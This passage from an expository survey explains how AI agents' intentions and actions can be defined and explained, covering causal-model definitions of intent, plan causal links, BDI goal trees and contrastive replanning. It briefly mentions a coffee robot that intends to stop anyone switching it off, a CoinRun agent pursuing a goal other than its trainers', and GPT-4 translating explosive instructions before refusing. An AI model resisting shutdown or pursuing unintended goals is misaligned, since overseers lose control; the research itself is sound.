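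This distinction matters in ethics because of the *doctrine of double effect*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) summarise the doctrine in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. An action with bad effects is permissible only if the good effects outweigh the bad, and the agent intends the good ones and doesn't intend the bad ones as either an end or a means. The law can be stricter. Ward and colleagues note that lawyers also recognise *indirect intent*, which covers side effects that were almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to murder the passengers, even though their deaths don't help him collect it.

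The distinction also constrains any logic of intention. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) points out that such a logic must not let us infer that people intend everything that follows from what they intend. Otherwise, we could infer that Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children.

### What if it were going to happen anyway?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention using causal models that also include the probabilities the agent assigns and a *utility function*, which scores each way things could turn out by how much the agent likes it. To test whether an agent intends an outcome, they suppose that the outcome will be the same whatever the agent does, and ask whether the agent still has reason to act.

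In one example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

What someone intends by an action depends on which alternatives we compare it with, just as the answer to a contrastive question depends on its foil. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. The pay is worth 5 points to him, impressing her is worth 3, and the work itself takes away 1, for a total of 7. If the alternative is no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because staying at home would be at least as good only if he got both anyway. But suppose the alternative is another job with the same pay that would please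 his parents, which is worth 2 points. That job scores 6, but it would score 9 if his girlfriend were going to be impressed anyway, so he took the first job only to impress her.

For an agent to intend a particular *result*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also requires that the result be the best one the agent thinks possible. A surgeon whose patient dies intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. But the definition also implies that people who buy lottery tickets intend to win the jackpot. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hope" would be a better word.

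Ward and colleagues object that, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent can intend something it can't influence. They imagine a program that recommends videos and gets the most points when the user falls asleep with the app running. The program can't make anyone fall asleep, but the definition implies that it intends the user to "watch" only when the user has fallen asleep, and not when the user watches because of what it recommended.

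Ward and colleagues' own definition keeps the basic idea. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other choice would have been at least as good for it, had that choice been sure to bring about the same outcome. In simplified symbols, with π for the policy the agent followed and π′ for an alternative,

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as under π in the circumstances W).

EU is expected utility, the average score weighted by probability. Y is a set of outcomes that includes the one we are asking about. W is the set of circumstances in which we fix them, and it must include the actual ones. (The full definition allows a different W for each outcome.)

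Y and W must also contain nothing superfluous, which excludes side effects from Y and luck from W. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If one signal doesn't arrive and the submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause it to enter.

We can apply the definition to the coffee agent. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for getting coffee and loses 1 for picking up a card, 2 for walking to the kitchen and back, and 1 for disturbing the neighbour. The trip then scores 6. The agent could instead stay at its desk, or walk to the kitchen without stopping for a card.

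| What happens anyway | Best alternative | Score | At least as good as the trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stay at its desk | 0 | No |
| It has coffee | Stay at its desk | 10 | Yes |
| It has a card in its hand | Walk straight to the kitchen | 7 | Yes |
| The noise disturbs the neighbour | Stay at its desk | −1 | No |

So the agent intended to get coffee and to have a card in its hand, but not to disturb the neighbour. It intended to have the card even though it valued the card only as a means. Ward and colleagues reach a similar result for a coffee-fetching robot, which intends to get the beans, run the machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before it has the coffee.

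This definition distinguishes "because it was Tuesday" from "because it wanted good coffee", which had the same form in Miller's causal models. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of causal arrows runs from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. Going to the shop can bring about good coffee but can't affect what day it is, so the agent can't have gone there with the intention of making it Tuesday.

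The definition also distinguishes the two bombers, provided we choose the right variables. If the children were going to die anyway, Terror Bomber would have no reason to bomb, but Strategic Bomber would still want to destroy the factory. Terror Bomber might argue that he needed the enemy only to *believe* that the children were dead. If the model has separate variables for the deaths and the belief, then by this definition he doesn't intend the deaths.

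Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem in a version of the trolley problem. Someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model separates hitting the man from killing him, the person intends only to hit him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. But Terror Bomber's excuse is hard to take seriously, which suggests that a more detailed model isn't always better.

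A different problem arises if Amelie sees two friends in Chicago, Carol and Steve, and seeing either one would have been reason enough to go. If she were going to see Carol whether or not she travelled, she would still travel to see Steve, and vice versa. She would stay home only if she were going to see both anyway, so the definition implies that she intended to see both.

This result makes sense for the version of the coffee agent that adds up points. But the result is the same for the version that works from a list, if it turns to the second goal after achieving the first. That version acts on just one of its goals, and we can't use the definition to find out which.

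### Testing learning agents and language models

We often don't know an agent's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which we fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test agrees with the other definition if the agent always chooses the best policy whatever we change, and follows its current policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternatives.

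When researchers put the coin right in front of the CoinRun program, it ran on to the end of the level as before. So getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running there. Another program, trained on levels with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues didn't test every combination of outcomes, which would be impractical.

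Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model advised taking the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this as evidence that the model had intended the user to get medical help.

In another trial, they told the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

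Another result is harder to interpret. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

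These demonstrations used a few prompts and were not a systematic experiment. In all of them, Ward and colleagues fixed an outcome for the language model by adding a sentence to the prompt, and the model may have reacted to something else in that sentence. The C-4 case makes this weakness obvious.

The behavioural test is also easy to pass. If an electric heater keeps a room warm, the thermostat leaves the boiler off, so by this test the thermostat intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that anything that adapts may count as having intentions under the test, and say that the test is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent. Bennett's unity condition would rule out the thermostat before we applied the test.

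### Why this action, why this plan, why this goal?

Explaining an action by its purpose can raise further questions. If the agent picked up its card to get coffee from the kitchen, we can ask why it had that plan, and then why it wanted coffee. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues organise such questions into a *ladder of intentions*. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes the ladder as running from the action at the bottom to the designer's intentions at the top, with each level causing the one below.

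At the lowest level of explanation, an agent's action results from its plan or policy and what it perceives. One level up, the plan results from the agent's goal and its information about the effects of actions. Above that, the goal results from its priorities. A piece of information belongs at least one level above what it is about. "My card is on the desk" is a perception, while "using a card in the machine gives me coffee" is about perceptions and actions, so it belongs one level higher. A learned value for an action in a given situation belongs there too, so we can ask the same questions about a planner written by a programmer and a policy learned in training.

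There are three questions at each level, and the coffee agent might answer them as follows.

| | What was it for? | What made the agent think this would help? | Why did it believe that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up its card | To carry out its plan | Its card was on the desk | Its camera showed the card |
| Its plan to use the kitchen machine | To have coffee | The machine gives coffee to anyone with a card | This had worked on earlier mornings |
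| Its goal of having coffee | To follow its priorities | Coffee ranks above returning a mug | Its programmer ranked them that way |

Montese gives an example of an answer at the level of priorities. A self-driving car is changing lanes when another vehicle suddenly cuts in, and the car brakes hard. The car was trying both to change lanes and to stay safe, and when it could no longer do both, it put safety first. She says current methods can't give this kind of answer because they either assume an agent has only one goal or look only for its most likely goals. She is working on a method that infers an agent's priorities from its behaviour.

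If we keep asking why a person did something, the answers usually end at something like comfort or survival. Dennett notes that nobody needs a further reason for wanting to be comfortable. For the coffee agent, the answers end at code that it can't change. We can still ask why the programmer wrote that code, but the answer will be the programmer's purpose, not the agent's.

Tracing a trained agent's action back through successive purposes eventually leads to a learning algorithm and rewards that somebody chose. The agent may not learn the purpose its trainers had in mind. For example, the people who trained a program to play the game CoinRun wanted it to collect coins, but it learned to head for the end of the level instead.

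According to Bennett, Dennett thinks that a machine has desires only because of what its owners want it for, and that an animal has them only because of what natural selection "designed" it for. This view fits awkwardly with judging desires by how well they predict behaviour. It implies that the CoinRun program wants the coin but is bad at getting it.

Bennett replies that people explained animals' behaviour by the animals' goals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. In his view, what an agent wants depends on how it behaves, or would behave, in different surroundings, not on how it came to be that way. On this view, the CoinRun program is trying to reach the end of the level and does it well, though its designers could still complain that they didn't train it for this.

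## Reading the answer from a plan or a tree of goals

To find out what the CoinRun program was trying to reach, researchers had to move the coin and watch what the program did. It is easier to find out why a planner or BDI agent acted, because it stores its goals, along with what its actions require and bring about, in a form that another program can search. Most of the answer to "why did you do that?" is already there, but it is hard to pick out the right part.

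### Following the links in a plan

A planner represents each action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before the agent can do it, and its *effects*, the facts it changes. The coffee agent's plan has three steps:

| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up its own card | The card is on the desk | It has a card |
| Walk to the kitchen | None | It is in the kitchen |
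| Use the machine | It has a card and is in the kitchen | It has coffee |

A *causal link* connects a step that makes a fact true with a later step that needs it. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) represents each link as a producer, a fact and a consumer. In the coffee example, picking up the card is the producer, "it has a card" is the fact, and using the machine is the consumer. A second link connects the walk with using the machine, and a third connects using the machine with the goal of having coffee.

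To answer "why did you pick up the card?", a program follows the links from that step until it reaches the goal. The agent picked up the card because the machine needs one, and it used the machine because it wanted coffee. The answer leaves out the walk to the kitchen, even though that is the next step, because the agent could have walked there without a card.

*Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) turns this procedure into a logical proof. A step counts as necessary if it supplies part of the goal or something that another necessary step needs. In the paper's example, a phone gives its user a plan for sending someone a photo. She has to open the album because she can only select a picture there, and she has to select one before she can press "send by e-mail". Pressing that button is part of the larger task of sending the picture, which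 is what she asked for. So the proof can move forward along the causal links, and also upward from a step to the task that the planner broke down into steps. The proofs are correct if the planner works correctly.

Seegebarth and colleagues use "necessary" to mean only that removing the step would spoil this particular plan. A different plan might not include the step. Going to the shop, for example, wouldn't require a card. Under their rules, a step can even count as necessary when the plan would work without it. Suppose the agent also has to bring a colleague his card, which works the machine just as well, and the plan has the agent pick up both cards. If the planner happened to link the agent's own card to the machine, picking up that card counts as necessary, though the agent could have left it on the desk.

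People may also ask why one step comes before another. Usually the earlier step supplies something that the later one needs. In other cases, the later step would undo something the earlier one needs. For example, if the agent has to hand in its card at reception that morning, it must do so after getting the coffee, because otherwise it would arrive in the kitchen without a card. Planners that use causal links look for steps that could break a link, and Seegebarth and colleagues record which steps the planner ordered for this reason. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation*, a tool that uses their method, answers both kinds of question in English or German.

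Some planners search forward from the starting state, one action at a time, and return a list of actions without storing causal links. A program can work out the links afterwards from the actions' preconditions and effects. These links correctly describe what each step contributes to the plan, but they are not evidence of how the planner chose that step.

### Assembling a home theatre

Bercher, Biundo and colleagues (2014), in *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, built this method into a system that helps people connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. Each action plugs in a cable, and its effect is that the signal reaches the next cable or device. One goal is for the television to receive the picture from the Blu-ray player. The system gives the user one step at a time, and she can ask the reason for it. If she asks why she has to plug a cable into the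 player, the system follows the video signal from one piece of equipment to the next until it reaches the television.

The same links help the system detect when a plan has gone wrong. After each step, it compares the actual situation with the expected one. A difference matters only if an earlier step supplied the fact and a later step still needs it. The coffee agent needs a new plan if it drops its card in the corridor, but not if somebody takes a colleague's card off the desk. In the home-theatre system, a broken cable can lead to a more complicated plan with adapters. Bercher and colleagues think explanations are especially important when a plan changes unexpectedly like this.

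They tested the explanations on 59 people, using a slide show that reproduced one fixed run of the system. Thirty of them saw two explanations at set points. These people were slightly less confident than the others that they had connected everything properly (4.50 against 4.66 on a five-point scale), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants were certain of their work even though they had forgotten some cables. Nobody had asked for the explanations, so the trial is only weak evidence of how useful they would be to someone who had.

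Causal links show what a step is for, but they don't explain why the planner chose this plan over another. To explain that choice, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) has the planner build a plan that includes what the user expected. A BDI agent often doesn't need this extra plan, because its programmer has already written down the alternatives.

### A tree of goals

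Most BDI agents choose their plans from a library of ready-made ones. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), each plan has a trigger, a condition and a body. When an event matches the trigger and the agent's beliefs satisfy the condition, the agent adopts the plan and starts to carry out the body.

A *goal-plan tree* shows how the plans in a library fit together. It breaks a goal into subgoals and actions, and gives the conditions under which the agent may choose each branch. This is Winikoff's tree for the coffee agent:

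- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Take its own card, if it is there
      - Borrow a colleague's card, if one is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Use the kitchen machine
  - Get pod coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to Ann's office
    - Take a pod
    - Use Ann's machine
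  - Get shop coffee, if it has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get the coffee

At both choices in this tree, the agent can take any option whose condition holds. Winikoff also allows for choices where the agent must take the first available option in a fixed order, and for choices where the conditions exclude one another, so at most one option is available.

### Three kinds of factor

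Winikoff's program answers "why did you do X?" with a list of factors, which it collects from the tree and from a record of what the agent did. There are three kinds:

- *Desires* are the goals above X in the tree. The program leaves out any goal at which the agent had to choose, because the option it chose is more informative. If we know that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, we don't need to hear that it wanted coffee.
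- *Beliefs* are the conditions that made X possible or ruled out something else. They include the preconditions of X and of everything the agent did before X, except those that an earlier step in the same sequence supplied. They also include the conditions on X and on the goals above it. Finally, wherever the agent chose freely, they include the conditions that failed for the options it didn't take.
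- *Valuings* are preferences. Wherever the agent chose freely and passed over an available option, the program reports that it preferred the option it took.

The word "valuing" comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their actions by what they like and dislike as well as by their goals and beliefs.

These rules produce the six factors the agent gives for picking up its own card. The table shows where each comes from and which remain if we ask why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card.

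| Factor | Where it comes from | Left when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | A goal above the action | No |
| Its own card was there | The action's own condition | Yes |
| A staff card was available | The condition on kitchen coffee | No |
| Ann was out | The failed condition on pod coffee | No |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | The choice of card | Yes |
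| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The choice of coffee | No |

### What the foil removes

To filter the list, the program finds the point in the tree where the paths to X and the foil F separate. For the two cards, this point is the goal of getting a staff card. The program drops all goals and conditions that lie above both actions, and all choices made above that point. It keeps the choice made at that point, because the agent could have taken the path to F there.

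The program also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, because Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about one action was presumably not surprised by the ones before it. Suppose a colleague asks why the agent went to the kitchen. By Winikoff's rules, the full answer has five factors: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, its own card was there, a staff card was available, Ann was out, and it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the colleague asks why it went to the kitchen *rather than the shop*, the program drops the agent's own card, which was a precondition of an earlier step, and keeps the other four.

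Even this shorter answer includes Ann's absence, which he doesn't need. It explains why the agent didn't go to her office, but not why it didn't go to the shop. The program keeps it because the agent chose between pods, kitchen and shop at a single point, and the filter doesn't separate the options there.

The filter removes none of the six factors if he asks why the agent picked up its own card rather than setting off for the shop. These paths separate at the top of the tree, so there is nothing above the choice to drop. The answer still includes the agent's preference for its own card over a colleague's, which has nothing to do with the shop. A foil shortens the answer a great deal when it is close to the action in the tree, but may not shorten it at all when it is far away.

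### When nobody names a foil

If someone asks "why did you do X?" without stating the foil they have in mind, Winikoff's program finds the answer for every valid foil and combines the answers. It leaves out a factor only if the factor is irrelevant for all of those foils.

A valid foil F is something the agent didn't do but could have done in place of X. Checking this directly would mean searching through the possible courses of events, so Winikoff uses the shape of the tree instead. X and F must lie on different branches of some choice, and each must be an action the agent could take first on its branch.

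Instead of picking up its own card, the agent could have borrowed a colleague's, gone to Ann's office or gone to the shop. Ann's office counts even though she was out, because the agent could have gone there on some other morning. We have seen that the shop leaves all six factors in place, so the combined answer has six factors too, and guessing at every possible foil is no better for this question than ignoring foils.

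The definition also oddly leaves the walk to the kitchen without a valid foil. The walk never begins a branch, because the agent must take a card first, and after that the tree contains no alternative to walking there. But a colleague who sees the agent leave its desk may not know about the card, and would ask about the walk first. He can still get an answer by naming the shop.

### How much shorter the answers get

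Filtering can only shorten an explanation, so Winikoff measured by how much. He generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, no more than five levels and no more than five branches at any node, limits based on a published tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For each action in each tree, he compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for every valid foil.

The foil helped more when the full explanation was longer. For full explanations with more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant. Winikoff also found large reductions in explanation length for two trees written by other researchers, one for controlling a lift and one for planning deliveries.

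This is good evidence that a stated foil keeps answers manageable in large programs. It doesn't apply to questions with an unstated foil, which Winikoff didn't include in the comparison. The conditions in the random trees were also meaningless labels, so the test could measure the length of an answer but not whether it contained what someone would want to know. (Winikoff separately tested some explanations on people, with mixed results.)

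### When the other option closed

Suppose the agent ranks Ann's coffee first, and a colleague asks why it went to the kitchen rather than to her office. "Ann was out" is a good answer, but he may have seen her at her desk at nine. Davies and Esfandiari (2026), in *Ex-Plan*, describe a program that also finds the moment when the alternative became impossible. It works from the agent's library of plans and a log of events, in four steps:

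1. Find the plan that produced the action.
2. Find a plan that would have produced the foil. If there are several, take the one whose trigger and conditions are most like those of the actual plan.
3. List the conditions that the foil's plan required and the actual plan did not.
4. For each of these, search the log backwards for the last event that made it false before the agent chose its plan.

In Davies and Esfandiari's main example, a household robot orders beer online rather than getting one from the fridge. The plan for getting a beer requires the robot to believe that there is one in the fridge, and the log shows when the robot dropped that belief. They note that Winikoff's method would also cite the lack of beer, but wouldn't identify that event. For the coffee agent, the corresponding answer would be that at, say, 9:40, it stopped believing Ann was in. The colleague would then know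 that he and the agent were both right.

Going back to the last relevant event may not be enough. In another example, a self-driving car turns left rather than right after a warning about traffic. *Ex-Plan* finds that the car dropped "right" as its choice of route, which tells little to a passenger who has just watched it turn left. The passenger wants to hear about the traffic, which is one step further back. The program can look for that step only if the log records enough about which plan caused which change.

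The two cards present a more serious problem. Both were on the desk, so the plan for borrowing a colleague's card had no failed condition, and there is no event to find. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that when several plans were available, the explanation depends on how the agent chooses among them, which the log would also have to record. Winikoff's program gives the answer "it prefers its own card", but only because it treats every free choice as a preference.

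Davies and Esfandiari tried *Ex-Plan* on three short programs, with one question for each. This shows that the method can work, but not how often it would find the right foil in a large library.

### Choosing the level of detail

*A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of explanation. The first explains the agent to programmers in terms of the programming language, the second to designers in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions, and the third to users in terms of the job the agent does. The program builds the first level from the log and each later level from the one below it. Yan and colleagues have a prototype of the first two levels but have not yet built the third.

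Moving between levels can change the answer as well as its wording. At the programmer's level, the prototype explains an action by the nearest goal that the action served. At the designer's level, it explains the action by the nearest event that caused it, such as the agent forming an intention, and explains that intention by a new goal. So the explanation of why the coffee agent picked up its card might be "to get a staff card" at the programmer's level and "because it adopted a plan for getting one" at the designer's level.

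*The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) does address users. Its program first builds an explanation from the log, then puts it into plain language, leaving out some events and translating the program's terms with a dictionary. Someone has to write a new dictionary for each application.

Planners face the same problem of detail. In the photo example, Seegebarth and colleagues could truthfully say that the picture was sent because the goal was to attach it to an e-mail. That sounds silly, because the user just wanted someone to have the picture. Their program can give this better reason if the planner's description of the task lists attaching a picture to an e-mail and sending it as one way of transferring it. A step usually has many possible explanations. For a plan with 47 steps, counting the larger tasks, the program found between 1 and 8,147 explanations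 per step within two seconds, but it had no measure of which was best.

Another option is to let the person decide how far to go. In Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, the person and the agent each reveal their own version of what happened, bit by bit, until they find where the two differ. If the agent says it believed Ann was out, the colleague can ask why and learn that it had seen her empty chair at 9:40. He may know that she came back at 9:45. Davies and Esfandiari object that he may have to ask many questions before reaching the one that matters.

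### What the card is for

Winikoff's six factors don't include the kitchen machine's need for a card, so they would not help the visitor who wonders what the card is for. An earlier version of the method, by Winikoff and colleagues, does include this by adding factors of the form "I did this in order to be able to do that later", which are causal links within a tree of goals. In the coffee tree, the link belongs to the subgoal of getting *a* card, since a borrowed one would work too.

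The earlier version also covers failed attempts. Suppose Jo, the academic in the original story, sets off for Ann's office, finds that she has left for a meeting, and goes to the shop instead. The explanation includes his failed attempt to get pod coffee. Without this, someone who had seen him walk to her office would find his route hard to understand.

### When the tree doesn't match the program

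All these answers depend on the tree or plan accurately describing how the agent works. If the programmer draws the tree by hand and later changes the program, the explanations will still describe the old program. But the tree or plan can fail to match the agent even if nobody has made a mistake.

Preferences are the most doubtful part. Winikoff's program infers that the agent prefers its own card from the fact that both cards were available and the agent took its own. It doesn't look up whether the agent has that preference. If the agent had taken whichever card came first in a list, as it did with the two colleagues' cards, the program would still report a preference that the agent didn't have.

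If the agent always checks for its own card first and borrows one only if its own is missing, the programmer should represent this as a choice in a fixed order. Winikoff's program then reports no preference and answers the question about the two cards with only one factor, that the agent's own card was there. An agent programmed this way could behave exactly like one that compares the two cards and prefers its own, so we couldn't tell which answer is right by watching it.

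Winikoff and colleagues support the agent's preferences by labelling each kind of coffee with its quality, cost and distance. The agent can then explain that it chose the kitchen coffee, although it was worse, because it was cheaper and closer. This is an improvement if the agent uses the labels to choose. If a programmer adds them afterwards to make the choice look sensible, they justify the choice but don't explain it.

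Goals may be missing too. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, point out that many BDI plans respond to an event without mentioning any goal. For example, a robot may return to its charger whenever its battery is low. Its designer wanted it to keep its battery charged but didn't write that goal into its program. If we ask why the robot left the room, a program that looks for a goal above the action will find none. Someone drawing a tree could add "keep the battery charged" to make the answer more helpful, but the robot still wouldn't have that goal.

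Bordini and colleagues propose changing the agents instead. They require every plan to have an explicit goal, and every reaction to an event to be part of a plan for some goal. They have added this requirement to two existing programming languages for BDI agents. A robot programmed this way really would have the goal it gave as its reason.

Another difficulty arises when one action serves two goals. The coffee agent that adds up points goes to the kitchen both to get coffee and to return a mug. The tree above places the trip to the kitchen only under getting coffee, so an answer read from it would leave out the mug. That answer would be correct for the agent that works from a list and never reads its second goal, but misleading for the one that adds up points.

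Running the program can reveal some of these errors. The coffee tree has four basic conditions: whether the agent's own card is there, whether a colleague's is, whether Ann is in and whether the agent has money. These give sixteen combinations, and a programmer could try them all to see whether the agent ever makes a choice that the tree rules out. Any such choice would show that the tree is wrong. If there are none, the programmer still has to read the code to find out whether the agent prefers its own card or just looks for it first.

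## Answering "why not the plan I expected?"

Most planners build a plan from a description of the available actions, a starting state and a goal. Unlike BDI agents, they have no ready-made alternatives to search. So when someone asks why the agent didn't follow a different plan, that plan usually doesn't exist yet.

There are two main ways to answer this question. One is to make the planner build the plan the person expected and compare it with the actual one. The other is to assume the person expected a different plan because they are mistaken about the world, and to look for the mistake.

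### Putting the foil into the problem

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues treat the foil as a condition that a plan has to meet. Someone who asks why the agent went to the kitchen rather than the shop wants to see a plan that includes the shop. Their program adds this condition to the planning problem, runs the same planner again, and shows the new plan next to the original.

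To find out which conditions they would need, they showed 15 people videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions. All but 17 fitted one of seven forms:

| Question | Times asked | What the new plan has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan? | 75 | Leave A out |
| Why A at this point rather than B? | 35 | Follow the old plan up to this point, then do B |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | Include A |
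| Why A before B? | 10 | Do A only after B |
| Why A outside this period? | 6 | Do A only within the period |
| Why A at this time, and not earlier (or later)? | 6 | Do A, but only before (or after) a given time |
| Why not A within this period? | 2 | Do A at least once within the period |

Krarup and colleagues use a planning language that has no direct way to require that a plan include a trip to the shop. It can specify which facts must be true at the end, so they turn the conditions into facts. To force a trip to the shop, they invent the fact "the agent has been to the shop", which only that trip makes true, and add it to the goal. To forbid the trip, they add the fact "the agent has not been to the shop", which is true at the start and which the trip makes false. To confine the trip to a certain period, they give it a precondition that is true only during that period. To put two actions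 in order, they give the later one a precondition that only the earlier one can make true. To replace A with B at a particular point, they work out what state the agent would be in after doing B and have the planner start from there.

Finally, the program checks the new plan against the original description of the world. The people responsible for a safety-critical system may have carefully verified that description, so they wouldn't accept a plan that works only in an altered one (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*).

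### Two robots and two pallets

The example in both papers is a warehouse with six shelves arranged in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Jerry starts at shelf 3 and Tom at shelf 5. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and a robot carrying a pallet can't set up a shelf. The robots can't be at the same shelf at the same time. Plans that take less time are better.

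The original plan takes 20 minutes. Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then moves to shelf 2, out of the way. Jerry carries pallet 1 to shelf 6, picks up pallet 2 there and takes it to shelf 1.

This plan looks inefficient because Tom leaves shelf 6 empty-handed although pallet 2 is there, so a user asks why Tom doesn't load it. With that action required, the planner finds a plan that takes 23.5 minutes, three and a half minutes longer than the original. Tom sets up both shelves, returns to shelf 6 and carries pallet 2 to shelf 1. Meanwhile, Jerry waits at shelf 5 with pallet 1 because Tom is blocking shelf 6.

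She may then ask why Tom doesn't load pallet 2 on its first visit, instead of setting up the shelf and coming back for the pallet. The program keeps the first three minutes of the plan, has Tom load pallet 2, and finds that the robots can't finish the job from there. Jerry has already picked up pallet 1, so both robots are carrying pallets and no shelf is ready. Neither robot can set up a shelf until it puts its pallet down, and it can't do that until a shelf is ready.

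The second answer explains why the user's first idea was slower. The first answer gives only the difference in time, so to find the reason she has to compare two lists of actions and notice that Jerry is waiting.

Krarup and colleagues tested whether a planner could answer such questions quickly enough for a conversation. They generated 840 constrained problems from random questions about twelve planning problems. The planner failed to solve 86 of them within the time limit, usually three minutes. For each of the twelve original problems, the median increase in planning time was less than four seconds. They also added up to twelve random conditions, one at a time, to each of 30 problems. The planner could still solve 20 of these problems with all twelve conditions.

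They then had 20 volunteers question the warehouse plan. Half saw the differences between plans highlighted, along with the costs, and the other half saw only the two plans side by side. When responding to statements that the explanations were satisfying, the first group gave a median answer of "somewhat agree" and the second "neutral". Both groups got new plans in reply to their questions, so the result supports highlighting the differences but doesn't show that replanning itself helps. Some volunteers still wanted reasons, including one who expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

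### When the condition misses the point

A plan can meet the user's condition without answering her question. When Cashmore and colleagues required Tom to load pallet 2 instead of leaving shelf 6, the planner had him pick up the pallet and immediately put it down again, and left the rest of the plan much the same. The user had wanted to know what would happen if Tom delivered the pallet, which she couldn't learn from this plan.

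Krarup and colleagues partly solve this by requiring the added action to contribute to a goal. Their program marks the facts that the action makes true, then marks any facts that later actions achieve using marked ones, and accepts a plan only if a goal ends up marked. They tried this on the question of why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. Without the requirement, Tom sets up the shelf for no reason and the plan takes 23 minutes. With it, Tom puts pallet 1 on shelf 4, picks it up again and takes it to shelf 6, and the plan takes 29 minutes. Tom now needs shelf 4 for the next step, but the whole detour is still pointless.

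A condition can also be stricter than the user meant. The program said that Tom couldn't load pallet 2 on its first visit to shelf 6, but this was only because the program kept the start of the old plan, in which Jerry picks up pallet 1. If Jerry had left pallet 1 where it was and gone to set up shelf 1, Tom could have loaded pallet 2 straight away. Both pallets would still have reached their shelves, though much later. So "impossible" is the right answer only if the user wanted everything up to that moment to stay the same.

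Krarup and colleagues reply that explanation is a conversation. A user who doesn't like the new plan can add another condition, or go back and try a different one. This works if she can see that the plan doesn't do what she meant, as when Tom picks up a pallet and puts it straight down. It is less helpful when the program only reports that there is no plan.

### When the expected plan is better

Sometimes the user's plan is better than the original. This often happened with the harder problems in Krarup and colleagues' tests, even though the questions were random. In the most extreme case, the original plan had a cost of 256 and the new plan's cost was about 85 lower. Adding a condition can rule out so many other options that the planner finds a good plan sooner. It doesn't create better plans, because any plan that meets the condition was already a solution to the original problem.

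In such cases, the true answer to "why not my plan?" is that the planner didn't find it. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, describes a program that can give this answer. In their example, the planner had ten seconds to find a way for a robot to reach a shelf. A simulated user then asked why the robot didn't go round the left side of the table. The program reran the planner until it found a path close to the one the user had in mind, and reported that the planner would have found this path with a 30-second limit.

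They showed this explanation and three others to 29 experienced roboticists, who gave each a median rating of 6 out of 7 for satisfaction. The same people gave a median of 4 to the reasons for failure that their usual planners provide. Three of them said the explanation about time should also include why the other path took longer to find.

A time limit also affects the answer when the new plan is worse. "Your plan would take 23.5 minutes" may only mean that this was the best plan the planner could find in the time it had, and the user's idea might allow a faster one.

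### When there is no such plan

If no plan meets the user's condition, she will probably want to know why. Often the condition conflicts with something else she wants. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes how Rebecca Eifler and colleagues find such conflicts. They call any yes-or-no feature of a plan a *plan property*, such as whether the agent is back within five minutes. They then look for dependencies, where a plan that has some properties cannot have others.

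Suppose someone wants the agent to bring good coffee, for free, within five minutes. Ann is out, and the only good coffee is at the shop, which charges for it and is ten minutes away. There are two conflicts:

- good coffee and free coffee
- good coffee and coffee within five minutes.

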